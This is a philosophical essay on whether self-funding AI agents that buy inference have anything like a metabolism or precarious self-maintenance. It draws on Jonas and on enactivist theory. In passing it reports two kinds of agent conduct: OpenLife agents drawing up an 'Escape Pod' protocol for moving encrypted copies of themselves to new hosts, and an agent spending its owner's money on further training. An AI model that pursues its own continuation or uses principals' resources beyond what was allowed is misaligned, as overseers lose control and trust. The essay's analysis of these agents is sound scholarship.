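The EcoBots have an energy reserve in Boden's second sense, and a more literal one than any wallet, because their capacitors hold the charge that will turn the wheels. Only the bacteria meet her third sense, since they use most of the food's energy to keep themselves alive, and the robot taps a small part of what they release. The group had called EcoBot I's power supply an artificial metabolism, but it titled a paper on the successor *EcoBot-II: An artificial agent with a natural metabolism*. The new description is rather apt, since the metabolism belonged to the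 bacteria.

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, built robots with the opposite combination of abilities. Their Truss Links are bars that lengthen and shorten, and magnets at the ends let them join into larger machines. A four-sided robot made of six bars picked up a seventh and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66 percent faster down a slope. Another robot shed a dead bar and replaced it with one it found. Each bar contains its own battery, so picking one up adds energy as well as material, which is closer to eating than plugging in a charger. But the robots found their parts ready-made, and a person at a keyboard controlled them in all the physical experiments.

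Boden's three senses sort these cases as follows:

| System | Depends on energy | Spends its own energy reserve | Uses energy to build and maintain its body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's programs | Yes | No | No |
| Norns in *Creatures* | Yes | Only in simulation | Only in simulation |
| Grey Walter's tortoises | Yes | Yes | No |
| EcoBots | Yes | Yes | No, though their bacteria do |
| Truss Link robots | Yes | Yes | No, though they can add and replace ready-made parts |
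| Self-funding agent | Yes | Only if money counts as energy | No |
| Yeast cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Objections to requiring a body

Someone who thinks a budget can be a metabolism may reply that Boden's third sense rules out software by definition. Boden (2003) later glossed metabolism in *Alien life* as "biochemical fine-tuning", which no program could have. Her argument from physical constraints makes a good case that any lasting body must take in energy and replace its parts, but it concludes that metabolism must be biochemical only by assuming that those parts are molecules. The Truss Link robots replace parts without chemistry. Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism accordingly, requiring that a robot grow by its own abilities and receive nothing from outside except energy and more robot parts.

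*OpenLife* similarly describes autopoiesis as defined by how processes are organized "rather than by any particular material". This is accurate about autopoiesis in general, but it helps the case for software less than it seems to. As Boden notes, Maturana and Varela counted a system as living only if it produced itself in physical space, and they did not regard their own computer simulation of a self-repairing cell as alive.

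A more radical opponent would drop metabolism from the requirements for life. Boden considers this herself, since scientists do revise such lists and she was willing to consider adding evolution to this one. She replies that biology has only strengthened the case for metabolism, and that the only reason to remove it is a functionalist view of life, on which only abstract organization matters. That view, she says, assumes what is in dispute. Her side also risks treating what it can't imagine as impossible, because biologists have only studied organisms that metabolize, and that sample can't tell us whether all life must. But winning this argument wouldn't help people who call a budget a metabolism, because it would only show that an agent might be alive without metabolizing.

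The objection to requiring chemistry is the stronger of the two, and it seems right to accept it for an analogy. An analogue of metabolism doesn't have to use molecules, just as an artificial heart doesn't have to be muscle. But it does have to use what it takes in to remake its own parts, which is the requirement in Boden's third sense that separates a yeast cell from an EcoBot.

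## Does paid inference rebuild the agent as food rebuilds an organism?

An engine and an animal both need regular supplies from outside, but only the animal makes its body out of what it takes in. The philosopher Hans Jonas built a theory of life on this difference. We could apply his theory to a self-funding agent by tracing what each payment buys and checking which of the agent's parts, if any, the purchase creates or replaces.

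### A form that has to keep changing its matter

Jonas left Germany as a young Jewish scholar, fought in the Second World War with the British army and settled in New York. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, quotes Jonas's later remark that physical danger during the war may have turned his attention to the body, which the philosophy he had studied largely ignored. Jonas set out his view in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), a collection of essays, of which the central one is "Is God a Mathematician?"

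In the essay, Jonas imagines a God who understands the world entirely through mathematics. Looking at an organism, this God would see particles arrive, stay for a while in a certain arrangement and leave. The biologists Dheur and Saupe (2019) explain in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas* that Jonas thinks this God would miss the fact that the organism is alive, because he is not alive himself.

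The mathematician would miss an unusual relation between form and matter. A pebble stays the same pebble by keeping the same particles, whereas an organism keeps its form, the way it is organized, while particles pass through it. Marcos quotes the essay's description of the organism's materials at any moment as "phases of transit for the self-continuation of the form". Jonas had held a version of this view for more than twenty years. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he told his wife that a living thing is an organizing form whose goal is itself, and that it gains independence from matter by constantly changing the matter it consists of.

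Jonas called this condition needful freedom. The freedom is that an organism doesn't depend on any particular matter, so a yeast cell can lose any one of its carbon atoms and remain the same cell. The need is that an organism must keep using its ability to exchange matter in order to exist, which Jonas expressed by writing that its "can" is a "must". When the exchange stops, the organism is dead, and its form and matter coincide because the body no longer replaces its particles.

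A change of matter isn't enough. A wave crossing a lake keeps its shape while the water in it changes, and so does a candle flame as wax vapor burns and drifts away, but Jonas didn't count either as an individual in the way an organism is. He thought an organism actively holds itself together, while a wave is only a shape that lasts. Dheur and Saupe read him as requiring that the flow of matter be necessary for the thing to go on existing and that the replacement come from within the thing. An old town hall whose bricks have all been changed meets neither requirement, since it could have stood with many of its original bricks and masons did the work.

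Jonas also made a bolder claim, that every organism is concerned with its own existence and that we can recognize this because we are alive too. Critics such as Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward reply that he reads human purposes into nature. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, defend him by arguing that scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a rule of method, not because they found that none exist. They add that anyone who argues against the existence of purposes is pursuing one, but accept that this argument covers only humans. They also concede that Jonas relied too heavily on how closely other organisms resemble us. We can use what he wrote about matter and form without settling this dispute. A biologist can trace sugar into a cell wall without deciding whether the cell cares about anything, and we can trace an agent's spending in the same way.

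### Food and fuel

Jonas objected to the common comparison of metabolism to fueling an engine. An engine turns fuel into exhaust, but its cylinders and pistons take no part in the transformation. Without fuel, the engine stops but remains the same machine. Metabolism, by contrast, produces the organism's body and replaces its parts, including those that carry out the metabolism.

Engines wear out, as organisms do, and organisms burn much of their food just to keep warm and move. But an engine can't use gasoline to replace a cracked piston, so a mechanic has to fit a part that somebody else made.

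Dheur and Saupe mention a 1954 magazine article, "The Fleeting Flesh", which said that 98 percent of the atoms in a human body are replaced every year. That figure probably overstates how much of the body is rebuilt, because much of the body is water, which can come and go without anything being remade. Protein is a better measure. Heart proteins last about 30 days, so a human heart would go through nearly three such lifetimes in the twelve weeks covered by the OpenLife researchers' published account. Running the agent sami over the same period did not change the weights of the Claude model behind it.

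Machines and organisms also differ in what happens when they stop. *Reconceptualizing the Organism* (Nicholson, 2018) uses the physics of systems that depend on a constant flow of energy to argue that an organism is more like a stream than a machine. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist reports one consequence, that a machine can be switched off and still exist, whereas an organism that stopped even for an instant would die, though this is too strong because a dormant spore can come close to stopping and revive years later. But the spore accumulates damage while dormant and has to repair it when it revives. A self-funding agent stops many times a day, whenever its scaffold is waiting for the next scheduled run, and its files don't decay in the meantime.

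In "Cybernetics and Purpose", another essay in the book, Jonas discussed machines that adjust their own behavior. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had argued that a homing torpedo behaves purposefully because it uses feedback to detect and correct its errors. Jonas replied that serving a purpose is different from having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it. To have a purpose of its own it would have to need something, and a torpedo stored in a warehouse needs nothing. An animal can't be stored like that, because its body keeps using itself up and has to be renewed. In his review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo summarizes the argument by saying that a goal-seeking machine's purposes are derived and "do not feed back into its constitution".

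Automaton's four tiers form a feedback mechanism of this kind, with thresholds that Conway Research chose. When the money is gone, the agent stops, but its files and the provider's weights stay as they were. That is why an owner on build or die can revive an agent by topping up its account. A defender might still argue that the agent, unlike the torpedo, suffers the result of its own failure because it stops. But earning would feed back into the agent's makeup only if the money paid for something that makes or renews its parts.

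### Getting food and metabolizing it

A person who buys bread with wages metabolizes it only after eating and digesting it, when their cells turn some of it into usable energy and some into new tissue.

Jonas's comparison of plants with animals shows how far apart getting food and metabolizing it can be. In Marcos's account, a plant's roots and leaves are already in contact with the nutrients it absorbs. An animal usually has to perceive food at a distance, want it and move toward it, and often has to chew it before any chemical assimilation begins. Humans have added more steps, such as working for money and shopping. Jonas saw this growing distance as a growth of freedom, but he doubted that it was a gain overall. As Di Paolo notes, he thought animals' extra freedom came with a more precarious existence. Animals still depend on metabolism to store the energy they move with, and plants metabolize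 just as animals do without having to hunt for food.

A self-funding agent can look for customers, choose between suppliers and put off spending when money is short. These abilities, which the oak lacks, make the agent more like a human shopper than a plant. But they correspond to getting food, so they can't show that it has a metabolism, the one process that the oak, the owl and the shopper share.

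Once paid, the provider runs the model on the text the agent sends and returns more text. Much of this output is gone as soon as the agent has acted on it, as when the scaffold sends an email or makes a payment, and inference used this way is fuel. But sometimes the scaffold saves the output as a note, an instruction or a piece of code that will affect later sessions, and if the agent assimilates anything, it does so this way.

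### What paid inference does to each part

The agent's parts differ a good deal in how much the inference it buys affects them.

| Part of the agent | What paid inference does | Who maintains or repairs the part |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Uses them | The developer trains them and the provider stores them |
| Working state during a call | Creates it | Nobody, since each call produces its own |
| Memory files | Adds to them and revises them | The scaffold, the hosting company and sometimes the people running the agent |
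| Self-description | Sometimes revises it | The same as for memory files |
| Program code | Uses it and sometimes adds to it or revises it | The agent in some cases, people in others |
| Hardware | Uses it | Staff of the provider and the hosting company |

The largest obstacle to comparing paid inference with food is that buying inference leaves the weights unchanged, and nearly all of the agent's abilities depend on them. Somemight reply that a cell also uses its DNA constantly without using it up, and the cell still metabolizes.

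In a short appendix to "Is God a Mathematician?", Jonas raised a problem for his own claim that life is a form with no fixed material. He wrote that DNA controls the metabolism of the rest of the cell but takes no part in the exchange of matter. He thought the same was true of an animal's nerve cells, which he believed were never replaced. If he was right, some parts of organisms keep the same matter, and his claim needs an exception.

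Dheur and Saupe argue that Jonas conceded too much. He had set aside mutation, and with it DNA repair, as well as the copying of DNA at cell division, when each new double strand keeps one old strand and gains a new one. Even without these, cells add and remove chemical tags on their DNA that affect which genes are active. Cells also copy the separate DNA in their mitochondria, which produce most of their ATP, between divisions. Nerve cells aren't permanent either. The adult human hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, gains about 700 new ones a day. Researchers established this from the radioactive carbon that nuclear bomb tests released between 1955 and 1963, which became part of the DNA of cells formed at the time.

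So an agent's weights differ from DNA in how they are maintained. Cells make, copy and repair DNA using energy and materials from food, whereas a self-funding agent neither makes nor repairs its weights. If a copy on the provider's machines becomes corrupted, the provider can load another. An agent could pay for further training, as the one in the blog post *The King and the Wizard* did with its owner's money. That would buy it a significant new part, but most agents buy only inference.

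Still, one unchanging part wouldn't rule out metabolism. Dheur and Saupe give the example of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm whose adult body has 959 cells, not counting those that produce eggs and sperm, and never replaces them. The worm metabolizes because it replaces material inside those cells. An agent with fixed weights might likewise renew itself somewhere else.

The agent's working state is the part with the fastest turnover. While a model is producing text, the chips hold intermediate results for everything it has processed so far, which it uses to calculate the next fragment. The machines discard these results at the end of the call, or soon afterward if the provider keeps them briefly to avoid repeating work, so the next session has to start with new calculations. Paid inference therefore repeatedly creates the entire working state, and the agent can do nothing without this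 state.

Paid inference meets the requirement that the flow be necessary, at least while the agent is active, but it does less well on the requirement that replacement come from within. The provider's chips produce each new state from the weights and the text they receive. The previous state is gone, and it had no part in making or repairing the chips or the weights, just as a television's picture is redrawn without rebuilding the television. A cell, by contrast, also replaces the enzymes and other machinery that make the replacements.

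Hardware comes closest to Jonas's literal meaning, since chips and disks are matter and wear out. But the agent doesn't replace them. A small part of what the agent pays presumably goes toward new machines, but the provider would need those for its other customers even if this agent had never existed.

Program code is a more promising case. Masumori and colleagues report that OpenLife's scaffold includes a "developer" process that can write a script the agent lacks, or ask a person for what it can't build. A seventh agent, kei, applies changes to code and settings under human supervision. So some of the inference in OpenLife produced parts of the agents, though a new script usually adds an ability rather than replacing a worn-out script.

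### Rewriting the files that shape the next waking

OpenLife's agents revise their memories and their descriptions of themselves, and this is the strongest candidate for self-renewal in a working agent. Each time an agent wakes, the scaffold loads several files into the model's input. POLICY contains its instructions for how to act, and SOUL and IDENTITY describe who it takes itself to be. The agent writes these files itself, using the same inference it needs for everything else.

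The software breaks the agent's experience into short statements and prompts the model to identify which are related, how, and how strongly. The answers form a network. The software also groups recent activity into actions and their outcomes, which the model evaluates in words. A change in behavior that repeatedly proves useful can then enter POLICY, and another process proposes edits to SOUL and IDENTITY. At the next waking, the revised files become part of the model's input and so influence what the agent does and later writes. *OpenLife* describes this as "a limited but operational self-reconstructive loop".

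The first agent initially woke every five minutes, and each new session had to read its predecessor's diary to find out who it was. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote SOUL around a greeting: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." Masumori and colleagues take this as evidence that a threat to an agent's persistence can lead it to reorganize its description of itself, but not as proof of a stable identity.

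The files seem to carry much of what makes one agent different from another. Sami and uro ran on the same version of Claude, and liv and ne shared a version of Gemini. The researchers measured how easily they could tell the six agents apart by what the agents wrote on their own initiative. The score was close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so the growing differences presumably came from the agents' accumulated files and histories. The evidence is imperfect, because the researchers were changing the software at the same time and the measure picks up an agent's interests more than its personality. But if these agents have anything like a form in Jonas's sense, the files are the most likely place for it.

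On that view, the agents have much of the freedom in "needful freedom". Sami's files could be moved to a different server or given to a different model, much as an Automaton agent keeps its name and memories when it switches to a cheaper model. OpenLife's agents drew up an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which an encrypted copy of an agent may move elsewhere once the others agree that its host machine has failed. An organism, by contrast, has to exchange its matter gradually and can't leave it behind all at once.

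In Jonas's terms, the agent *can* rewrite its files, but a need to rewrite them is much harder to find, because they continue to exist either way. If sami had never touched SOUL again, the scaffold would have loaded the same text at every later waking. Disks do fail, and a hosting company copies its customers' files onto new ones, so a file can keep its form while its matter changes, but inference plays no part in that copying.

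One way to separate renewal from revision is to imagine surroundings that never change. A yeast cell in a perfectly constant supply of sugar water would still have to replace its enzymes, because they break down on their own. An agent whose customers, websites and prices always stayed the same could use one set of files and scripts indefinitely. In the real world it often has to revise them. For instance, OpenLife's agents began to record how far they trusted each contact after liv accepted a stranger's access key by email and ran a command with it. This was sensible and may well have helped the agents survive, but it was learning. Animals also learn, but they have to metabolize whether or not they do.

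A good objection to this test is that an agent keeps producing records as long as it works, even if the world around it never changes. Eventually it has more records than its model can read at once, so someone or something has to condense and organize them. This need comes from the agent's own activity, just as an organism's need to get rid of waste comes from its own.

*OpenLife* tested how useful this housekeeping is by asking twelve questions about 82 of sami's files. One method gave the model an index of the entire memory and used 20,226 tokens of text per question. Another followed links in the network that the model had built earlier and used 721, about 28 times fewer. A model acting as judge rated the network's answers slightly more relevant, at 2.53 out of 3 against 2.36, although the index gave broader coverage. Twelve questions are too few to conclude much from the difference in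 relevance, but the saving in text is large. The agents had already paid for the inference that built the network, and the network made later inference cheaper.

This is probably as close as OpenLife gets to metabolism. The inference becomes part of the agent and helps it keep going. Masumori and colleagues write that the constant reweighting and pruning of memory "echoes" the idea that an organism actively maintains its structure, which seems fair. But the resemblance is incomplete, because a simple rule that deleted the oldest records would also stop the memory from overflowing, without using any inference. The agent would forget a lot and might do worse work, but it would still run, whereas a cell that got rid of its old proteins without making new ones would die.

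The agent also only partly meets the demand that renewal come from within. Its earlier writing shapes its later writing, so the changes aren't simply something people do to it. But the model performs every revision, and none of the revisions produces or repairs the model. In Jonas's account, an organism has to eat to keep its parts in existence. Paid inference can change what an agent knows, how it behaves and what it calls itself, but it doesn't keep the agent's parts in existence.

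### A trading agent with too much money

At least one group of designers has applied Jonas's idea of needful freedom directly to an agent's money. Bardo's *Economic Mortality* is a draft specification for "Golems", software agents that trade cryptocurrency and are meant to die. It cites Jonas on the "can" that is a "must" and states that a Golem's balance in USDC, a stablecoin, "is its metabolism". According to the specification, an agent with $500 will make different decisions from one with $5, and needful freedom gives those decisions their weight.

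A few paragraphs later, Bardo acknowledges "a philosophical contradiction". The design is about scarcity and the meaning that comes from a limited life, but a Golem with a reasonable amount of money may not experience much scarcity. Hosting costs about 20 cents a day, and backup copies of its knowledge cost another four. On those costs alone, $500 would last

$$\frac{\$500}{\$0.24\ \text{per day}} \approx 2{,}083\ \text{days}$$

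or more than five and a half years. Inference shortens this considerably. With the $1.32 a day that the specification estimates for a calm market, the money would last about 320 days, and with the $3.24 it estimates for a volatile falling market, about 144. These are still long periods for an agent whose designers want one generation to replace another. Low funding would kill a Golem before it had accomplished anything, and higher costs would mean burning money for no reason.

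Bardo's solution is to let a Golem also die at random or because its predictions have become too inaccurate. This may work as a design, but it moves further from Jonas. For him, an organism's need comes from the way its body exists, not from the size of its supplies, so a carp in a pond full of food has to metabolize as continuously as a hungry one. A Golem's need weakens as its balance grows, because that need came only from the balance.

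The specification also has a Golem cut back on "dreaming" when it runs low on money. In dreaming, the Golem consolidates what it has learned and tries out new ideas. This takes 5 to 10 percent of its inference spending when it is doing well and nothing in its last hours, and it stops dreaming before it stops trading. Bardo expects this to be dangerous, because an agent that learns less will make worse predictions and lose money faster. But that depends on the market changing. If prices kept following the old patterns, the Golem could trade just as well for years without dreaming. A starving animal also uses less energy, and will break down its own muscle for fuel, but it can't stop making new proteins.

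## Would the agent's processes run down without one another?

A cell's processes keep one another going. In *The Enactive Approach* (2014), Ezequiel Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson used this mutual support as the basis of a procedure for identifying living bodies, or anything else that sustains itself the same way. Their school of thought, enactivism, grew out of Maturana and Varela's work on autopoiesis and explains minds through what living bodies do to stay alive.

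The procedure depends only on which processes stop when others stop. An agent whose files and weights never need renewing fails Jonas's test, but it could still pass this one.

### Drawing the arrows

People usually decide by convention where a system begins and ends, as geographers do when deciding which streams belong to a river. Di Paolo and Thompson think a living body is different because it keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, and an observer who follows their procedure should find this whatever conventions they start with.

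The observer lists some processes, intervenes on each one and records what happens to the rest. Some interventions only alter another process, which Di Paolo and Thompson call a contextual effect. Turning up a thermostat, for example, makes the room settle at a higher temperature. Unplugging the air conditioner, by contrast, stops temperature regulation. Process A enables process B if, in the given circumstances, removing A makes B stop. The observer draws an arrow from A to B for each enabling relation.

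She then looks for a set in which every process receives an arrow from another member and sends one to another member. This property is operational closure. If A → B means that A enables B, a set S is operationally closed when

$$\forall P \in S \;\; \exists\, Q, R \in S \setminus \{P\} : \quad Q \to P \;\text{ and }\; P \to R$$

Each process in the set is enabled by another member and enables another member. The process that enables it can also be the one it enables, so two processes are enough.

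Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of a cell. Without the membrane, the catalysts inside would drift apart and the reactions would slow down or stop. The reactions, in turn, produce the components that repair the membrane. An observer who overlooked the membrane would miss this mutual dependence, but it would still exist.

A closed set can still depend on things outside it. Plants need sunlight, but the sun isn't part of the set because it would shine without them. A closed set can also support things that do nothing for it, as when a tree's shade lets moss grow.

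Di Paolo and Thompson point out that closure occurs even in simple computer grids where each square keeps its state because its neighbors keep theirs. They therefore add precariousness, the condition that each process in the closed network would stop or run down without the network's support. An arrow already means that one process stops without another, but the further condition is needed because a process can have several sources of support, and an observer may not have found them all. A process isn't precarious if outside support alone would keep it going after the rest of the network disappeared.

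Di Paolo and Thompson call a system autonomous if it is both closed and precarious. Such a system is always decaying, because each of its processes tends to stop and only the others keep it going. It needs energy and matter from outside to "buy time" against this tendency.

### From work to money and back

At least four processes in a self-funding agent might together form a closed set. Customers pay for the agent's work (earning). The wallet keeps a positive balance (funding). The provider runs the model on the agent's text (inference). The scaffold carries out the actions in the model's output (work).

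The agent's processes appear to form a closed loop, in which each enables another and depends on another. Work enables earning because without it the agent has nothing to sell. Earning enables funding, though an agent with savings may keep funding itself for months after it stops earning. Funding enables inference because the provider refuses requests from customers who can't pay, and inference enables work because without it the scaffold has no actions to carry out. Electricity, the blockchain and the customers' own incomes are outside the loop, as the sun is outside the plant's.

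Many ordinary things have a loop like this. A vending machine's sales pay for new stock, which makes further sales possible. So the analogy with metabolism depends on precariousness, meaning whether the agent's processes would run down without one another. We can test this by intervening on the agent in five ways.

| Intervention | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the wallet | Inference, work and earning | The files, the code, the weights and the provider's service to others |
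| Let a donor refill the wallet | Nothing, even if earning stops | Funding, inference and work |
| Waive the fee | Nothing, provided that no halt rule steps in | Inference and work, with no need for earning or a balance |
| Erase the memory files | The agent's continuity with its own past | Inference, payments and work from a blank start |
| Shut the provider down | Inference, work and earning | The files, the code and the money |

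The agent's other processes depend on its funding. If a thief empties the agent's wallet, the agent stops at its next request for inference, even though its software works and its services are still in demand. It is gone for good only if the hosting company deletes its files. Someone has to delete them or set up software that does, whereas a cell that loses its membrane falls apart without anyone's intervention.

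When a donor refills the wallet, as with OpenLife's allowance, the agent's funding no longer depends on its earnings. This doesn't yet count against the agent, because a goldfish is also fed from outside and still has a closed network inside its body. *OpenLife* describes its agents' persistence as "routed through enabling relations" with budgets, platforms, human overseers and other agents. Apart from the links between the agents, though, these are mostly inputs from outside. The remaining question is whether a closed network is also left inside the agent when a donor supplies the money.

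The remaining candidates inside the agent are the scaffold, the inference and the memory files. The scaffold enables inference by sending text to the model. But inference doesn't enable the scaffold, which would keep running on schedule and receiving error messages if the model never replied. Inference does enable revisions to the memory files, so a closed loop would require the files to enable either inference or the scaffold.

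Erasing the agent's files would test whether its other processes depend on them. Provided that the files don't include the wallet's secret key, the scaffold still runs the model, the provider still charges for it, and the agent still acts, although without its record of its customers or what it promised them. It may well earn less as a result, and could eventually run out of money. But the immediate effect is contextual, meaning that it changes how the other processes run without stopping them. The files don't depend on the agent either, since they last whether or not it rewrites them.

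Erasing the files may still end this particular agent. If sami's identity lies in what it has written about itself, then whatever runs afterward seems to be a new agent using sami's wallet, which makes the files essential to who sami is. But closure concerns what keeps the processes running, and they would run just as well for the new agent.

The agent's code looks like a better candidate for mutual dependence, since some agents write parts of it. OpenLife's agents, for example, can change how often they wake. Inference then produces part of the scaffold that makes further inference possible. But once the agent has saved the change, the code works without further inference to maintain it, whereas a cell must repair its membrane for as long as it lives.

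The agent stops if its compute provider shuts down, just as it does if it runs out of money, and money doesn't help unless another provider is available. By itself, this shows only that the agent depends on its surroundings, as every organism does. Unless we count the provider as part of the agent, its role is like the sun's, since it would keep running without this customer.

### Free food and free computation

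If the provider and the hosting company stopped charging, an Automaton agent with an empty wallet might still halt, because the halt rule that Conway Research published depends on the agent's credit balance and not on whether it can obtain inference. The agent would then be "dead" with all the free computation it could use. The same could have happened to OpenLife's nyx, whose model ran locally.

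So the owner also has to delete the halt rule. After that, the agent doesn't need customers, a balance or even a wallet. The scaffold will keep waking it on schedule whether it works hard, produces nonsense or does nothing.

An animal given free food still has to metabolize it. Hospitals can feed patients through a vein, so that they don't need to find, chew or digest food. But the patient's cells still have to take up the sugar and amino acids, release energy from them and build new proteins. If the cells stopped doing this, the patient would die even with the drip running. By contrast, an agent given free computation appears to have nothing left to do to keep existing.

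A defender might point out that the agent also has to maintain its scaffold. Providers retire old models and change their request formats, so an agent that never updated its scaffold would eventually receive only errors. A capable agent could do this upkeep, but the need for it comes from changes in other people's software. A provider could remove that need by keeping its old service available, just as it could remove the fee.

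The comparison may be unfair, because we can imagine a waiver for organisms too. Tiny machines might one day repair a cell's membrane and replace its enzymes as they wear out. The cell's own metabolism could then stop without the membrane failing, and the membrane would no longer be precarious by Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. So precariousness depends on circumstances for cells as well as for agents.

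Still, the two waivers differ in how much work they shift to someone else. The repair machines would have to take over an enormous amount of chemistry that the cell used to do for itself. A provider that waives its fee takes on no new work, because it was already running the model. The agent contributed only the payment, which the computation itself never needed.

### Halting and running down

The best reply on the agent's behalf is that its own run stops when nobody pays. The provider's machines carry on, but they are running other customers' agents. Oxygen likewise remains in the air after someone dies, which doesn't show that the person's breathing was independent of the rest of their body. Whether one process enables another depends on the circumstances, and in the actual circumstances the provider doesn't waive the fee.

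Some definitions of precariousness would support this reply. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), which sets out conditions for artificial agents that use language, adopts the researchers Birhane and McGann's idea that precariousness makes continuation "contingent and consequential". It treats precariousness as something engineers can build in, and lists "disembodied strategic language agents" as lacking it, presumably because they face no consequences when they do badly. A self-funding agent does face consequences, so it might meet this one condition.

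The usual answer is that a rule halts the agent, whereas an organism runs down. A candle flame is a simple case of running down. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* describes how a flame's heat keeps it above the temperature at which wax burns by vaporizing more wax and drawing in fresh oxygen. If the temperature drops too far, the flame goes out without any rule to halt it. An electric lamp on a coin meter goes out because the meter cuts the current, but the lamp itself is unchanged and will light again when someone inserts another coin.

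People without money can also face a rule, since shops won't give them food for free. But the rule only keeps food from them. Starvation is a process in their bodies, and it would be the same on a desert island with no food or shops. When a provider refuses an agent's request, no comparable process follows inside the agent.

Biologists who simulate cells have had to think about this distinction because a simulated cell needs some condition for dying. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, call a limit extrinsic if the modeler imposes it and intrinsic if it follows from the processes that keep regenerating the cell. In one model they discuss, a simulated *E. coli* bacterium exposed to antibiotics dies when a hole in its wall passes a critical size. That threshold is extrinsic, but it represents the point at which a real bacterium would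 burst from damage to its wall.

A modeler can therefore get the threshold wrong. Biologists used to think a cell was bound to die once the outer membranes of its mitochondria began to leak. Later work, McShaffrey and colleagues report, showed that cells can recover if enough mitochondria survive. Nobody could make a similar discovery about an agent's halt rule, because the rule is set by choice, as when Suzuki picked the floor for his blockchain account.

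The balance does seem to run down, though, because an idle agent still owes rent on its server. Di Paolo and Thompson discuss a similar case, computer models in which a variable decays over time. They argue that such a variable can represent part of precariousness but not all of it, because in a truly autonomous system the conditions that make the variable decay would be precarious too. In the agent's case, those conditions are a price list and some billing software, which don't depend on the agent.

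Parts of the agent's run also decay physically. The usual kind of memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to rewrite it many times a second. Without this, the model's working state during a call would vanish. But the provider's circuits do the rewriting for every customer, so the part of the agent that decays fastest gets its upkeep from outside. The files that the agent writes for itself barely decay.

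*Pregnant Agencies* interprets precariousness in a way that gives decay less weight. Everything that depends on a flow of energy tends to decay, so organisms are set apart by a tension between producing themselves and keeping themselves distinct from their surroundings. An organism has to stay open enough to take in what it needs, but it would dissolve if it opened up completely. An agent has a weak version of this problem because it has to accept messages from strangers to earn money, which is risky, as the case of OpenLife's liv shows. But an online shop faces the same risk, and for both it is a security problem, since neither is producing itself.

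### Spores, tardigrades and frozen embryos

One could argue that an agent can't really die for lack of money, because its owner can restart it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a broader argument by De Collibus, that language models can be switched off and restarted without being "alive" or "dead". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also emphasizes that a language model does nothing between inputs, so it has no ongoing activity that could be disturbed. This is true of the model but less true of the whole agent, since some of OpenLife's supporting processes run while the agent is at rest.

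Organisms can stop and start again too. Bacteria form spores with almost no metabolic activity, and McShaffrey and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a spore is still viable. Tardigrades, animals about half a millimeter long, can dry out until their metabolism is barely detectable and revive when they get wet. They have also revived after about thirty years in frozen moss. Fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, where chemical reactions practically stop, and embryos stored for about thirty years have developed into healthy babies.

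At −196 °C, a frozen embryo's processes have all stopped, but its structure remains, and somebody else decides whether to restart them. The same is true of an agent whose account is empty. The embryo is therefore a serious problem for the view that an agent can't be precarious if it can be paused.

But an organism has to be prepared before its metabolism can stop safely. A bacterium spends several hours building a spore with a tough coat and a nearly dry interior. Many tardigrades survive drying only if it happens slowly enough for their bodies to prepare. An embryo can't prepare itself, so technicians replace much of its water with protective chemicals before cooling it, and the clinic has to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen. Once the embryo thaws, it has to resume its metabolism or it will break down, so it can't wait at room temperature until someone has the money to continue.

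An agent needs no such preparation. It is normally paused between runs, and if its scaffold saves its files as it goes, it can stop between any two actions without losing anything. If it stops in the middle of a call, it loses at most an unfinished reply.

Dormancy also has a natural limit. McShaffrey and colleagues cite evidence that dormant yeast cells die as they lose the ability to use their genes to make what they need. The closest equivalent for a paused agent would be a failing disk, but a good hosting company keeps copies. Otherwise, how long an agent can stay paused is a matter of policy, like build or die's 24-hour limit.

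Bacteria and agents also differ in what they can rebuild after stopping. *The Nature of Organization in Living Systems* uses "seed" for the smallest state from which a self-organized system can regenerate all its components. A bacterial spore comes fairly close. Given water and nutrients, it grows back into a bacterium that makes its own enzymes, membrane and DNA. An agent's saved files can restore its habits and plans, but they can't regenerate the weights or the chips, which must already be available.

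So an owner's ability to revive an agent is poor evidence that the agent isn't precarious, and critics of the metabolism comparison should probably not rely on it. The case of the waived fee is better evidence because it concerns what a running agent has to do to keep running.

### Three kinds of fragility in a glider

The biologist's contrast between imposed and intrinsic limits does not necessarily rule out software, even though everything in a program happens according to rules that someone wrote. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) apply the idea of precariousness to a world that consists only of rules, using an example from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970.

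The game takes place on a grid of squares, each of which is live or dead. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) gives the rules for each step. A dead square with exactly three live neighbors becomes live. A live square with two or three live neighbors stays live, and any other live square dies. The glider is a small pattern that changes shape as squares become live or die, and after four steps it returns to its original shape, one square further along a diagonal. The glider lasts only because this pattern keeps re-forming in new squares, since the squares themselves don't move.

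Beer and Di Paolo distinguish three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They argue that each kind depends on which features a system's definition hardwires and which emerge. Emergent features fall apart without continuous upkeep. In the Game of Life, the grid, the two states and the rules are hardwired, so a glider never has to maintain them and can't damage them. The glider itself emerges and can be lost.

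Systemic fragility is a danger to the whole system. McShaffrey and colleagues treat the glider's surroundings as a series of disturbances, some of which it survives. A live square in the wrong place next to it can turn it into something other than a glider at the next step. An agent can also be lost as a whole, for instance if it edits its own code badly and can't start again. Running out of money doesn't destroy the agent in this way, because its organization stays intact in its files until somebody deletes them.

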